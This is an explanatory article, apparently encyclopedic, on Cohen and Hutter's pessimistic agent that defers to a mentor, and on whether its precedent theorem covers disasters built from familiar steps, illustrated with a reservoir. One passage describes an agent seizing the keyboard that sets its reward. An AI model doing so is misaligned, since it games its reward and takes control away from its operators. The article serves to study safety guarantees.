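# Catastrophes assembled from individually precedented actions

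## The agent that defers to a mentor, and the objection to its guarantee

A catastrophe assembled from individually precedented actions is a disaster in which every step is of a kind that someone has taken before, usually without harm. The harm comes from how the steps combine or from a change in circumstances. The subject belongs to the theory of safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent chooses actions, receives an observation and a numerical reward after each one, and learns to choose actions that bring more reward. One way to make an agent safer is to make it conservative, or reluctant to do anything new. But a conservative agent that judged novelty one action at a time would have no reason to avoid a disaster made entirely of precedented actions.

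Cohen and Hutter (2020) formalized conservatism in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They defined an idealized agent and proved that, with high probability, it never causes an "unprecedented event" by its own action. The objection is that this guarantee does not cover disasters that result from a combination of actions that each have a precedent.

### Failures that nobody has specified

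Cohen and Hutter observe that in a sufficiently complex environment, nobody can write down every bad outcome in order to forbid each one by rule. They therefore want an agent that avoids failures its designers never thought of or could not describe formally.

In a simple environment, an agent can avoid catastrophe by watching a mentor, who may be a human or a policy that people already trust, and taking only actions it has seen the mentor take from the current state. In a complex environment, however, the same state rarely recurs. The environment may also change, so an action that was once safe from a given state may now be dangerous from that state. Another approach is to plan for the worst case within a margin of error around known transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one state to another). But knowing those probabilities with uniform accuracy requires having already observed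 every failure state the plan should avoid.

Learning by free experiment is no safer. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents whose performance approaches the best possible in any environment of a very broad class, and concluded that a guarantee this strong rules out safe behavior. The agent with a mentor is guaranteed only to do at least about as well as the mentor in the long run, though it is hoped to do better.

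### How the agent plans

Suppose the agent operates a reservoir, with a human operator as its mentor. At each step the agent sets the gates, reads the instruments and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for how well the reservoir serves its users. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards since the agent started. A plan, or policy, is a rule that selects an action for any history.

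The agent does not know how the reservoir behaves, so it keeps a countable set of world-models. A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of the next observation and reward for any history and action. Every world-model starts with a weight above zero, and the weights sum to one. After each step, the agent multiplies each world-model's weight by the probability that model gave to the observation and reward that occurred, then rescales the weights to sum to one again. Two world-models that have made identical predictions so far therefore keep their initial ratio of weights, however long the history grows.

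World-models may depend on the whole history, so the agent can consider the hypothesis that closing a gate three times in one month has an effect that closing it twice does not. The construction requires the true world-model to be in the set. Cohen and Hutter note that the set can be all semicomputable world-models (roughly, those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below), which is large enough to make this requirement harmless. With that set, nobody can count on computing the weights in any reasonable time, and Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal for practical systems to approximate.

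To compare plans, the agent needs a single number for each plan in each world-model. It uses expected discounted reward:

value = (1 − γ) × expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and makes later rewards count for less. The factor 1 − γ keeps the result between 0 and 1.

An ordinary Bayesian agent would average this number over all its world-models, in proportion to their weights. The pessimistic agent takes world-models in descending order of weight until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β, the pessimism level. These world-models form the covering set. A plan's pessimistic value is the lowest value that any world-model in the covering set gives it. The agent picks the plan with the highest pessimistic value and repeats the calculation at the next step.

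A calculation with invented figures shows the effect. In it, the reservoir agent has three world-models and considers three plans: holding water back, releasing it steadily, and doing what the operator would do.

| World-model | Weight | Hold back | Release steadily | Operator's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflows resemble past years | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The season turns wet | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
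| High water damages the dam | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Averaging over the models favors holding back, which has a value of about 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the operator's policy and 0.59 for steady release. With β = 0.95, the past-years and wet-season models form the covering set, since their combined weight is 0.97. The worst value for holding back is then 0.70, and the agent still chooses it. With β = 0.98, the agent must also include the damaged-dam model, even though it gives that model only a 3 percent chance of being true. Including it lowers the pessimistic value of holding back to 0.02, so the agent switches to steady release, whose pessimistic value is 0.50.

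Pessimism therefore makes the agent reluctant to try new plans. When the history includes many tests of a plan, the world-models with much weight agree about its results, so the worst estimate is close to the others. Those models can disagree more about an untested plan, and only the lowest estimate counts. Cohen and Hutter make a similar, informal argument about control over the reward itself. An agent may consider one hypothesis that reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and another that it depends on which numbers someone types at a certain keyboard. Enough weight on the keyboard hypothesis gives an ordinary agent a motive to seize the keyboard. If both hypotheses are in the covering set, the pessimistic value of seizing it can be no higher than its value under the satisfaction hypothesis, which is presumably small. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as motivation and don't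 claim that it settles the problem.

### When the agent defers

An agent this cautious would explore little and might never discover that a better plan exists, so the mentor does the exploring. At any step, the agent can defer and let the mentor choose the action.

To decide whether to defer, the agent also keeps a weighted set of mentor-models, which are hypotheses about the mentor's policy. It updates their weights only at steps where the mentor chose the action. At each step, the agent follows this procedure.

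1. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, each with probability equal to its current weight.
2. It computes X, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model from the current history.
3. It computes Y, the highest pessimistic value that any plan achieves.
4. It draws a positive random number Z, for instance uniformly between 0 and 2.
5. It defers if X is greater than Y + Z. It also defers, whatever X and Z may be, if Y is zero.

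In the reservoir example with β = 0.98, Y is 0.50. Suppose the agent has no doubt about the operator's policy. If it draws the past-years model, X exceeds Y by 0.20, and a uniform Z falls below that gap one time in ten. If it draws the wet-season model, the gap is 0.10 and the chance is one in twenty. Under the damaged-dam model, the operator's policy is worth less than Y, so the agent does not defer. The weighted chance of deferral at this step is about 9 percent. With β = 0.95, Y is 0.70, no draw of X exceeds it, and the chance is zero. Greater pessimism lowers Y, so the agent tends to defer to the mentor more often.

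Under what Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition, the agent defers when Y = 0, meaning that every plan looks worthless under some world-model in the covering set, because it then has no basis for preferring any plan. To ensure that this happens only finitely often, they assume that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some small positive amount. The agent still considers zero reward possible but never observes it. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, an AI Alignment Forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen, writing as michaelcohen (2020), adds that if the operators broke this assumption, the performance results would fail but the safety results would still hold.

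### What Cohen and Hutter prove

The main performance result, Corollary 6 in the paper, is that with probability one, the value of the agent's pessimistic plan at least matches the mentor's value in the limit, as time goes on.

The proof relies on the fact that, as the history grows, every world-model in the covering set comes to agree with the true one about what will follow from the agent's actual behavior, including its deferrals. Suppose the mentor's policy were better than the agent's plan by some fixed margin infinitely often. At those moments the agent would defer with a probability above some positive floor, so it would see the mentor's policy over stretches of one step, two steps and so on, and the covering set would come to predict those stretches correctly. If the advantage lay in the early steps, the agent would already have found it when planning, because following the mentor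 for a while is one of the plans it can choose. The advantage would therefore have to lie ever further in the future, where discounting shrinks it below any fixed margin, and that contradicts the supposition.

Cohen and Hutter would have preferred a finite bound to a result about the limit. They note that bounds on total loss are impossible in general environments because of traps, which are mistakes that no later action can repair. The definition also restricts the guarantee, because both values start from the history the agent has produced. If the agent has already ruined the reservoir, Corollary 6 compares its prospects with what the operator could earn from a ruined reservoir. Past disasters don't count against the agent, so protection against disasters has to come from something other than this corollary.

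The agent can also do better than its mentor. In a toy case, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives one half. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, at any pessimism level. Cohen and Hutter expect something similar with human mentors, though only on informal grounds. People often fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99 percent certain, and an agent with β = 0.99 could be expected to use them. They prefer the design to an imitation learner because they hope it will outperform its mentor. An imitation learner would also match its mentor and rely on the mentor less and less.

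Corollary 7 is that the probability of deferring tends to zero. The agent defers when the mentor seems to offer much more than its own plan, and Corollary 6 and the more general theorem behind it rule this out in the limit. The noise Z keeps tiny remaining differences from triggering deferral at every step. Rohin Shah, in a summary posted as a comment under michaelcohen's post, describes the agent as querying the mentor finitely many times. The corollary is weaker than that, because a probability can fall to zero so slowly that deferrals never stop. The paper establishes finiteness only for the zero condition.

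The safety result is Theorem 11, the precedent theorem. It applies to any event, defined as a set of histories that each end in an action, that a computer can recognize within a certain budget of time and memory. If β is high enough, then with probability as close to one as the designers like, the agent will never cause the event during its lifetime unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers don't need to know how to describe the event, as long as they have an upper limit on how hard it is to compute. The example that Cohen finds most interesting is the event "Everyone is probably about to be dead."

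He is less sure that the agent would be useful at such a setting. A lower β suffices for simpler events, but complicated events require a β very close to one. An agent that pessimistic needs more observations before it acts and might never become much better than a human. Shah raised the same concern, doubting that a method with no knowledge of human values could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. A later post, *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?*, argues that there is no principled way to set β. It also asks what a conservative agent should do if it unexpectedly finds a red button connected to nuclear weapons, since the button might start a launch or cancel one. These criticisms concern the agent's usefulness and the choice of β, not the theorem's coverage.

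### The objection

The reservoir can also illustrate a problem of coverage. Between them, the agent and the operator have carried out three operations many times: filling the reservoir to the top of its normal band, closing the spillway (the channel that carries surplus water around the dam) so that a crew could inspect it, and holding back releases through the outlet gates to save water.

Suppose the reservoir has room for another 16 million cubic meters of water at its usual level, and for 10 million at the top of the normal band. Any more runs over the crest and may wash the dam away. A two-day storm brings 12 million, and in that time the spillway can pass 6 million and the outlet gates 4 million. If the water is at the top of the band and only the spillway is closed, the reservoir must store 8 million, which fits. If only the outlet gates are closed, it must store 6 million, which also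 fits. If both are closed but the water is at its usual level, the whole 12 million fits. The water runs over the crest only if the storm coincides with all three operations: raising the water to the top of the band, closing the spillway and closing the outlet gates. The inflow then exceeds the available room by 2 million cubic meters. In a dry spell, with an inflow of 1 million over two days, all three together do no harm.

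As an argument, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some catastrophes consist wholly of actions that someone has taken before.
2. The guarantee covers only what is unprecedented.
3. Therefore the guarantee misses those catastrophes.

This argument appears in neither Shah's comment nor the post about the red button. The closest the paper comes to it is a remark about other designs, in which a mentor monitors the agent and steps in when something looks wrong. Cohen and Hutter warn that such a mentor may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to critical failure. They add that this can happen even if the mentor could be trusted never to stumble into that failure, simply because the sequence is too complicated to find by accident. An operator who watches the gates may see three routine operations and no reason to intervene. The warning is about human vigilance, which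 the precedent theorem does not rely on for its protection, but Cohen and Hutter do grant that steps which raise no alarm can add up to a disaster.

The first premise is hard to deny, and in the formal setting it is nearly trivial, because Cohen and Hutter assume a finite set of possible actions. An agent that acts by pressing keys will soon have pressed every key, and any disaster it could cause after that would consist of precedented actions. If actions are defined more broadly, so that "closing the spillway" counts as one action, the premise becomes a claim about particular disasters, and the reservoir example supports it.

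The objection comes in two forms. In the sequence form, the combination of actions is new, because nobody has ever had the reservoir full, the spillway closed and the outlet shut at the same time. In the changed-circumstances form, the operator has done all three together in several dry autumns and nothing happened. The only new thing is the storm, or a hillside upstream that has lost its forest and now sheds rain much faster. Someone could answer the sequence form by pointing out that the combination is new. That answer doesn't work against the changed-circumstances form, because the agent would be repeating exactly what is in the record.

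Both forms depend on the second premise, in which "what is unprecedented" can refer to actions or to events. Shah's example suggests actions. He writes that, with high probability, the agent will never push the big red button unless it has seen the mentor push it. This is a correct instance of the theorem, because pushing the button for the first time is an event. But a reader who took it for the whole theorem would think that the agent checks each action against a list of familiar ones. If the guarantee worked that way, the argument's conclusion would follow immediately.

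Some proposals for conservative agents judge familiarity by a plan's parts. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes planning that prefers plans similar to the elements of previously approved plans, and each of the three reservoir operations is such an element. The post *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* suggests scoring a plan by the lowest reward prediction among its pieces, so that any piece can veto the whole. It looks at pieces because a person has met each part of putting on a sock many times, but the exact whole, with this sock in this place, is always new. Three operations with good records would produce no veto, so the plan would pass. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone when its current state is close to states in which it earlier asked for help, and otherwise asks again. Whether it would stop before the storm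 depends on what the state includes. If the state records only the water level, it would look familiar, but if it also records both sets of gates and the forecast, it could be far from anything in the record.

The precedent theorem is about whether events are novel, and an event can depend on the whole history up to the latest action. If the second premise is about events, it is true, but the conclusion no longer follows from it. For example, every gate movement at a reservoir may be routine even though the event "the dam overtops" has never happened there. To save the argument, an objector would have to show that some catastrophes are also precedented as events, or that the agent can cause one without triggering the theorem's protection. Whether either is possible depends on which sets of histories count as events and what it takes for an event to have already happened.

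## What "unprecedented" means

Cohen and Hutter settle both points with two short definitions. Write H* for the set of all finite histories of completed steps and A for the set of available actions. An event E is any subset of H* × A. Each member of E is therefore a record of everything so far, followed by one more action whose result has not yet come in. Definitions 9 and 10 fix when an event occurs:

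- E happens at time t if the history up to and including the action at time t belongs to E.
- E has happened by time t if, at time t or any earlier time, the history up to and including that time's action belonged to E.

An event is unprecedented at a given step if it had not happened by the step before.

At the reservoir, the event "the spillway is closed" is the set of all histories whose latest action closes the spillway or leaves it closed. The event "the spillway is closed with the reservoir full" contains only the histories in that set whose last gauge reading was at the top of the normal band. An event can also depend on the distant past, as "the third closure this month" does. It can also be an omission, because leaving the gates alone is one of the actions available at every step. "Thirty days without a release" happens with the thirtieth such action.

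An event is a set of histories, and it happens at the moment of an action, before anyone sees the result. If the latest action is about to send water over the crest, "water runs over the crest" can't be the event, because the history doesn't contain that result yet. The nearest event is the set of histories whose latest action makes overtopping probable. Cohen's example, "Everyone is probably about to be dead," has this form. Defining events by histories also means that two situations with identical records count as the same situation.

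Once an event has happened, it has happened in every continuation of that history, even if it is no longer happening. After the crew reopens the spillway, for example, the event "the spillway is closed" is no longer happening, but it has still happened. The precedent theorem concerns only the change from never having happened to having happened once.

### Three looser readings

In ordinary speech, "precedented" usually describes an action. It might mean that the mentor has taken the action before, has taken it from the present state, or might take it now. The same step can be precedented under one of these readings and not under another, and none of them matches Definition 10.

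Suppose the reservoir is at the top of its normal band, the spillway is closed for inspection, and the agent is about to close the outlet gates. Since the agent was switched on, the operator has closed the outlet forty times, nine of them with the water this high, but never with the spillway closed as well. Under these conditions, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the operator would close the outlet.

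| Reading | Is closing the outlet precedented? |
|---|---|
| The mentor has taken this action before | Yes, forty times |
| The mentor has taken it from this state | Yes, if the state is only the water level; no, if it includes the spillway |
| The mentor might take it now | Yes, with probability 0.001 |
| Definition 10 | Yes for the event "the outlet is closed"; no for "spillway and outlet are closed with the reservoir full" |

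Judging by the action alone ignores the circumstances, which is why this reading makes the objection look decisive.

Cohen and Hutter reject the rule of judging precedent by the action and the state together in complex environments. If the state includes every instrument reading, no state has occurred before, so the agent can never act alone. If the state is only a summary, such as the water level, it recurs often but may leave out the fact that the spillway is closed.

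The test of what the mentor might do now depends on the mentor's current dispositions, not on the record of past actions. An action can therefore pass even if nobody has ever taken it, or fail even if the operator took it every day last year. Cohen and Hutter derive a guarantee of this kind in Corollary 12, about actions that the mentor has no chance of taking.

Under Definition 10, a step is precedented or unprecedented only with respect to a particular event. The same step can repeat a familiar event and also cause a new one.

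The theorem covers the looser tests based on the record as special cases. "The outlet is closed" is an event, and so is taking any other single action. The set of actions is finite, so the designers can make β high enough to cover all these single-action events. The agent then probably takes no action until the mentor has taken it. This result is derived here by adding up the theorem's failure probabilities for the separate actions. The same reasoning applies to any finite list of states that a program can recognize with little enough computation. But the theorem also applies to events that combine several actions and circumstances, so it can still restrict a step that passes the looser tests.

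### Whose history counts

Definition 10 refers only to the history and does not distinguish between steps the agent chose and steps the mentor chose. So if the agent causes an event for the first time, which the theorem makes improbable but not impossible, that occurrence is a precedent like any other.

The record begins when the agent is switched on. The operator may have thirty years of experience, and engineers elsewhere may have watched many dams overtop, but the record includes none of this. A disaster that people know well therefore counts as unprecedented if it is absent from the record, and the theorem applies to it just as it does to a disaster nobody has imagined.

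This weakens the objection's first premise, which is about actions that "someone" has taken before. A combination of gate settings that destroyed another dam decades ago is precedented in the history of engineering, but not in the theorem's sense. By the same rule, a harmless operation such as closing the spillway for inspection is unprecedented on the agent's first day, however many times the operator did it the year before.

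Reading about a disaster does not create a precedent for it either. If the agent reads an engineering report on a dam that failed, its history will contain a description of overtopping, and its weights may shift toward world-models in which high water is dangerous. But the history still doesn't belong to the set of histories in which the latest action makes overtopping of this dam probable.

### What a precedent uses up

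The protection comes from a world-model that Cohen and Hutter construct in their proof for each event. This model, called the doom model here, is identical to the true world-model until the event happens, and predicts zero reward forever after.

Until the event happens, the doom model and the true world-model make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value. This ratio is the event's relative weight, which Cohen and Hutter write as c_E. If the covering set includes the doom model, any plan whose next action makes the event happen has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then chooses a plan with a positive value or, if none exists, defers to the mentor.

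When the event happens for the first time, the doom model gives any positive reward a probability of zero. Real rewards are always positive by assumption, so the next reward permanently reduces the model's weight to zero. After that, the theorem doesn't protect against the event.

Suppose the operator closes the spillway for the first time in the record, while the water is low, and nothing goes wrong. The invented figures below show how the relative weights of three events change.

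| Event | Before the closure | After it |
|---|---|---|
| The spillway is closed | 1/100 | 0 |
| The spillway is closed with the reservoir full | 1/400 | 1/400 |
| Spillway and outlet are closed with the reservoir full | 1/5,000 | 1/5,000 |

One harmless closure has ended the protection for "the spillway is closed" but not for the two narrower events. Every history with the spillway closed and the reservoir full is also a history with the spillway closed, so a precedent for a narrow event is a precedent for any broader event that contains it, but the reverse does not always hold. Each step ends the protection for every event that the current history belongs to, and for no others.

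Even a harmful first occurrence ends the protection. If the operator's mistake sends water over the crest and causes a calamity, but the next reward is 0.01, that reward refutes the prediction that rewards will be zero forever. The agent can still learn from the event in the ordinary way. World-models that predicted very low rewards after overtopping gain weight, and plans that lead to overtopping score poorly in those models. But the strength of this caution depends on the evidence about the consequences.

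Each repeat of an event counts as a separate event. "The spillway is closed for the second time" has its own doom model, which the first closure leaves intact. The same is true of the third closure and the hundredth. However, each doom model needs its own share of the initial weight, and the shares can't add up to more than one, so they must shrink toward zero as the number of closures grows.

An extremely pessimistic agent would start with no precedents, because nobody has acted yet. If the covering set includes a doom model for each single action, every plan has a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent defers to the operator. When the operator takes an action and a positive reward follows, the reward rules out the doom model for that action, so the agent becomes freer to act as the operator creates precedents.

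Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor take N steps first and using the resulting weights as the agent's initial weights. This can raise the weight of the true world-model and so make the theorem's bound more useful. The mechanism also implies a drawback that they don't discuss. Whatever the operator does in those N steps refutes the corresponding doom models, and restarting the record at step N does not bring them back. Protection against the next closure of the spillway would have to come from the doom model of a different event, "the spillway is closed after step N", which will usually have a smaller weight because it is more complicated.

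### How finely to describe a step

Any set of histories can be an event, even a set with one member. One such set contains only the present history, which is every gauge reading since the agent started, followed by the action now under consideration. That event can't have happened before, because every earlier history was shorter. Some unprecedented event therefore happens at every step, whatever anyone does, so no agent can avoid them all. The event "someone takes an action", on the other hand, happens at the first step and is never new again. Between these extremes, closing the outlet on the day in question has forty precedents if the event is any closure, nine if it is a closure at high water, and none if it is a closure at high water with the spillway shut.

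The precedent theorem is consistent with this because the β it requires can depend on the event. For each event that a program can recognize within the budget, some β below one is high enough, but Cohen and Hutter do not claim that a single β is high enough for all such events. No single β could be, because the covering set passes any β below one after finitely many world-models and so holds only finitely many doom models at a time.

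Some unprecedented events, such as "the ten-thousandth step begins", are unavoidable even when their doom models are in the covering set. When that step comes, every available action causes the event, so every plan has a pessimistic value of zero and the agent defers. The operator then causes the event, as the theorem permits.

The reference class problem in philosophy and statistics is a related difficulty. Estimating the chance of harm in one case from past frequencies requires choosing a class of similar cases, and any case belongs to many classes with different frequencies. An engineer might estimate the risk of the outlet closure from all forty past closures or only from the nine at high water. For frequencies, the engineer can narrow the class as long as enough cases remain to count. For precedents, the number of past cases can't show where to stop narrowing, because one earlier case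 is enough to make a precedent and a sufficiently narrow description always leaves none.

### Grue and the doom model

*The New Riddle of Induction* (Goodman, 1955) raises a deeper version of this difficulty. Suppose all emeralds examined before some time t are green. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defines "grue" as applying to things examined before t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before t is then both green and grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but for emeralds first examined after t, the first predicts green and the second predicts blue. Goodman writes that "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," and concludes that past regularity alone can't justify a prediction.

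A doom model has the same structure as the grue hypothesis. In the true world-model, rewards continue as usual, while in the doom model they do so only until the first time both sets of gates are closed with the reservoir full, and then stop forever. The record supports both models equally, and they differ only in a case that nobody has observed.

For Goodman, the grue hypothesis is a nuisance that a theory of induction should exclude. The pessimistic agent needs hypotheses of this kind because they make it avoid new events. But it can't use all of them. In another grue-like world-model, releasing water is safe until next March and fatal afterward. If the covering set contained enough models like that, for every action and every month, the agent would always defer.

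A critic cannot defeat the guarantee just by describing a disaster so that it has a precedent. Consider the event "the outlet is closed before June, or an action makes overtopping probable in June or later". If the operator closes the outlet in April, this event has happened, and overtopping the dam in July would be precedented under that description. But the ordinary event, "an action makes overtopping probable", still has no precedent, and its doom model keeps its relative weight. Since only the lowest estimate counts, one such model in the covering set is enough to stop the agent. The agent can apply many descriptions at once, unlike someone predicting the color of an emerald, who must choose between green and grue.

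The objection therefore works only if every relevant event at the step that causes the disaster already has a precedent. An event is relevant if its doom model would be in the covering set at its original relative weight. One description under which the disaster is familiar is not enough. If the disaster is a new combination of familiar parts, the objection depends on whether the combination's doom model has enough weight to be in the set, so showing that the parts are familiar does not settle it.

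The designers would find it hard to exclude artificial events like the one with the June clause. One proposal is to exclude descriptions that refer to particular times or places, but Goodman replies that almost any description can be rewritten to include or hide such a reference: "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green". "Green" itself can seem artificial to someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" applies to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all others if they are green. That person would define green things as those examined before t that are grue, together with all others that are bleen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry explains that the two languages are symmetrical, so neither grammar nor meaning can show which one is suitable for prediction.

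Goodman's own solution, as the same entry describes it, relies on what he calls entrenchment. People have made many more predictions with "green" than with "grue", and when two hypotheses have equally good records, Goodman prefers the one whose terms are better established. Designers could apply this to events by giving more weight to those that engineers have long had words for, such as "the spillway is closed with the reservoir full". But this rule would give less weight to failures nobody has a word for, which are the ones Cohen and Hutter most want the agent to avoid.

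### Simplicity and the choice of language

In Cohen and Hutter's theory, the agent's set of world-models and their initial weights determine which description applies. This involves two kinds of simplicity that are easy to confuse.

Whether the theorem covers an event depends on how much computation it takes to check for the event, because if the check takes too much, the event's doom model might not be in the agent's set. An event can take little computation to check for and still need a very long program to describe it.

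Infinitely many world-models can't have equal positive initial weights that sum to one, so some events must receive more protection than others. The usual approach is to give more weight to simpler hypotheses, those with shorter descriptions. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes the standard formal version, named after Ray Solomonoff, in which each additional bit of a program's length halves its contribution to a hypothesis's weight.

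With weights of this kind, the single-history event that is new at every step gets almost no protection, because a program that recognizes it usually has to contain nearly the whole record. A program that recognizes "the spillway is closed with the reservoir full" needs only a gate position and a gauge reading, so the doom model for that event gets much more weight. The agent can therefore ignore most of the novelty that comes only from describing events in detail, while still responding to combinations of circumstances that can be described briefly.

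But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Neth illustrates this with a string of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so a Solomonoff predictor based on something like Python would expect another zero. Neth points out that in a "gruesome" language, with different basic operations, the second program is shorter. Hutter (2009) also acknowledges the problem in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, noting that the odd hypothesis becomes the simpler one when "grue" and "bleen" are the available predicates. He had argued earlier that Solomonoff's theory overcomes such difficulties, but he lists grue among the problems that deserve closer study.

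At the reservoir, the choice of language affects which disasters the agent guards against. If water level and gate position are basic terms, dangerous combinations of them have short descriptions. In a language whose basic terms mix gate positions with days of the week, "the outlet is closed on a Tuesday" might have a shorter description than "the outlet is closed with the reservoir full". An agent with the same β could then hesitate to close the outlet on Tuesdays and overlook the water level.

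Defenders of the simplicity approach reply that the choice of language matters less than it seems. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for a string differ by at most a fixed translation constant, whatever the string. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses this fact to argue that grue is a "small-n effect", which becomes less important as learning problems become more complicated. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly argues that the choice of language affects predictions only when the data are short, and that putting existing knowledge in front of the data largely removes the effect even then.

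These replies are good when the data keep testing the rival predictions, but they don't apply to unprecedented events. Different languages give the doom model different initial weights relative to the true world-model, and that ratio stays fixed until the event happens. The translation constant limits the difference between two languages, but a constant of ten bits allows the doom model's initial weight to differ by a factor of about a thousand. To give the same guarantee, the distance between β and one would have to change by the same factor.

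Research on AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent that maximizes expected reward under weights like Solomonoff's, supports the same conclusion. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that the reassuring results about prediction have no counterpart for AIXI. It doesn't explore enough to correct the bias in its initial weights, so the bias persists indefinitely, and badly chosen weights can make it misbehave drastically. This persistence is also useful to the pessimistic agent, because the doom model keeps protecting against an event only because ordinary experience can't reduce its relative weight. But it also makes the influence of the language permanent.

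Nobody has found a neutral language that would remove the choice. One idea is to require a short translator from the chosen language into some reference language, or the reverse. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers both versions and concludes that they only move the choice to the reference language. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, relates the difficulty to a widely held view in Bayesian philosophy that initial weights express assumptions suited to some circumstances and not others, and that no set of weights is universal. Solomonoff's weights are also not computable, so a real system would need an approximation. Neth shows that different computable approximations don't always converge, so even the reassurance about long-run prediction can fail for them.

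Designers can still choose the language deliberately. A reservoir engineer would build it from water levels, inflows and gate positions, and many dangerous combinations would then have short descriptions without anyone listing them. This is much easier than cataloguing disasters, but designers must still guess which terms would give an unforeseen disaster a short description. A high enough β makes up for a poor guess, as long as the event is within the computing limits, but it also makes the agent more dependent on its mentor.

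## A sequence of familiar actions treated as one new event

The sequence form of the objection can be answered directly, because a combination of familiar actions is also an event. Filling the reservoir, closing the spillway and closing the outlet have each been done many times, but the spillway and outlet have never both been closed with the reservoir full. The precedent theorem applies to this combined event even though its parts are familiar. If the pessimism level is high enough for this event, the agent will probably not complete the combination, however routine the last step looks.

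The objection is strongest if the operator has already tried every pair of conditions without harm. In that case, he has closed the spillway at high water, closed the outlet at high water, and closed both at low water, so only closing both at high water is new.

An event can also specify an order. For example, "the last three operations were filling, closing the spillway and closing the outlet, in that order" is the set of histories that end that way. If the danger depends only on the final state, an event defined by that state covers every order. The combination can also arise through inaction, if both sets of gates are already closed and rain raises the water to the top of the band.

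### The theorem and its bound

For any event E within the computing limits, Cohen and Hutter prove this bound in Theorem 11:

probability that the agent's own action ever makes E happen for the first time ≤ (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the true world-model's initial weight and c_E is the event's relative weight. The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, except for steps the mentor chooses.

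By the definition of c_E, the product in the denominator is the doom model's initial weight, meaning its share of the agent's belief at the start. The bound is therefore the share of belief that the agent may leave out of its covering set, divided by that weight. If the share left out is a hundredth of the initial weight, the failure probability is at most 1 percent. The bound exceeds one, and so gives no assurance, when the share left out is larger than the initial weight. With β = 0.98, this happens for every event whose doom model starts with less than 2 percent of the agent's belief.

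### The proof at the reservoir

Suppose the true world-model starts with a weight of 0.20 and the relative weight of the three-part event is 1/5,000. The doom model then starts with a weight of 0.00004. Let β be 0.99999, so the agent may leave out at most 0.00001 of its belief. The invented weights below show how belief in the two models changes over the sequence.

| Moment | True world-model | Doom model |
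|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.00004 |
| The water reaches the top of the band | 0.25 | 0.00005 |
| The spillway closes, after a month of odd weather | 0.10 | 0.00002 |
| The agent considers closing the outlet | 0.10 | 0.00002 |

The weights change, but their ratio stays at 5,000 to 1 because the two models still make the same predictions. Two familiar steps have gone well, but neither success is evidence against the hypothesis that the third step is fatal.

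A world-model that weighs more than 1 − β must be in the covering set, because all the other models together weigh less than β and could not reach the agent's threshold. The doom model weighs 0.00002 when the agent considers closing the outlet, so it is in the set.

As a result, closing the outlet has a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent either follows a plan that leaves it open or defers to the operator.

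The remaining risk is that the true model's weight drops too far. If it fell to 0.05, the doom model would weigh 0.00001 and the agent might leave it out. A long run of unusual weather could lower the true model's weight this far by favoring a false world-model for a while. The reciprocal of the true model's weight is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value, and Cohen and Hutter use a result about martingales to limit the risk.

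An example with two world-models, each with a weight of 0.5, shows why. The reciprocal of the true model's weight is 2. The true model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.2, and the rival gives it 0.4. If it rains, the true model's weight falls to 1/3 and the reciprocal rises to 3. If it stays dry, the weight rises to 4/7 and the reciprocal falls to 1.75. The expected reciprocal is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1.75, which is still 2.

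By Doob's inequality, a nonnegative martingale has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. Cohen and Hutter explain that if the chance were higher, a bettor could profit on average from a fair game by buying a share at the starting price and selling it if the price rose c-fold. At the reservoir, a fall from 0.20 to 0.05 would quadruple the reciprocal, so the probability of that fall is at most 25 percent. The theorem's formula gives the same bound, 0.00001 divided by 0.00004. Lowering the bound to 1 percent requires a β of 0.9999996.

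The inequality holds for any policy, so the agent's choice of actions cannot raise the risk above the bound. The bound also does not depend on how harmless each step looks. The agent can fail only if evidence about ordinary matters, such as rainfall, misleads it badly enough.

The same argument shows that the agent has no motive to assemble the combination. In Corollary 14, Cohen and Hutter prove that, with at least the same probability, an unprecedented event is not "possibly instrumentally useful" to the agent, meaning that no plan has a positive pessimistic value from the moment it makes the event happen. The pessimistic value of a plan to close the outlet tomorrow can include today's reward, but nothing after the closure. The agent may still fill the reservoir to save water, but not to bring about the combination.

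### Computing limits and prior weight

The theorem protects against an event only if the agent's world-models include the doom model and that model has enough initial weight for the chosen β. These two requirements are easy to confuse because both concern how complicated the event is.

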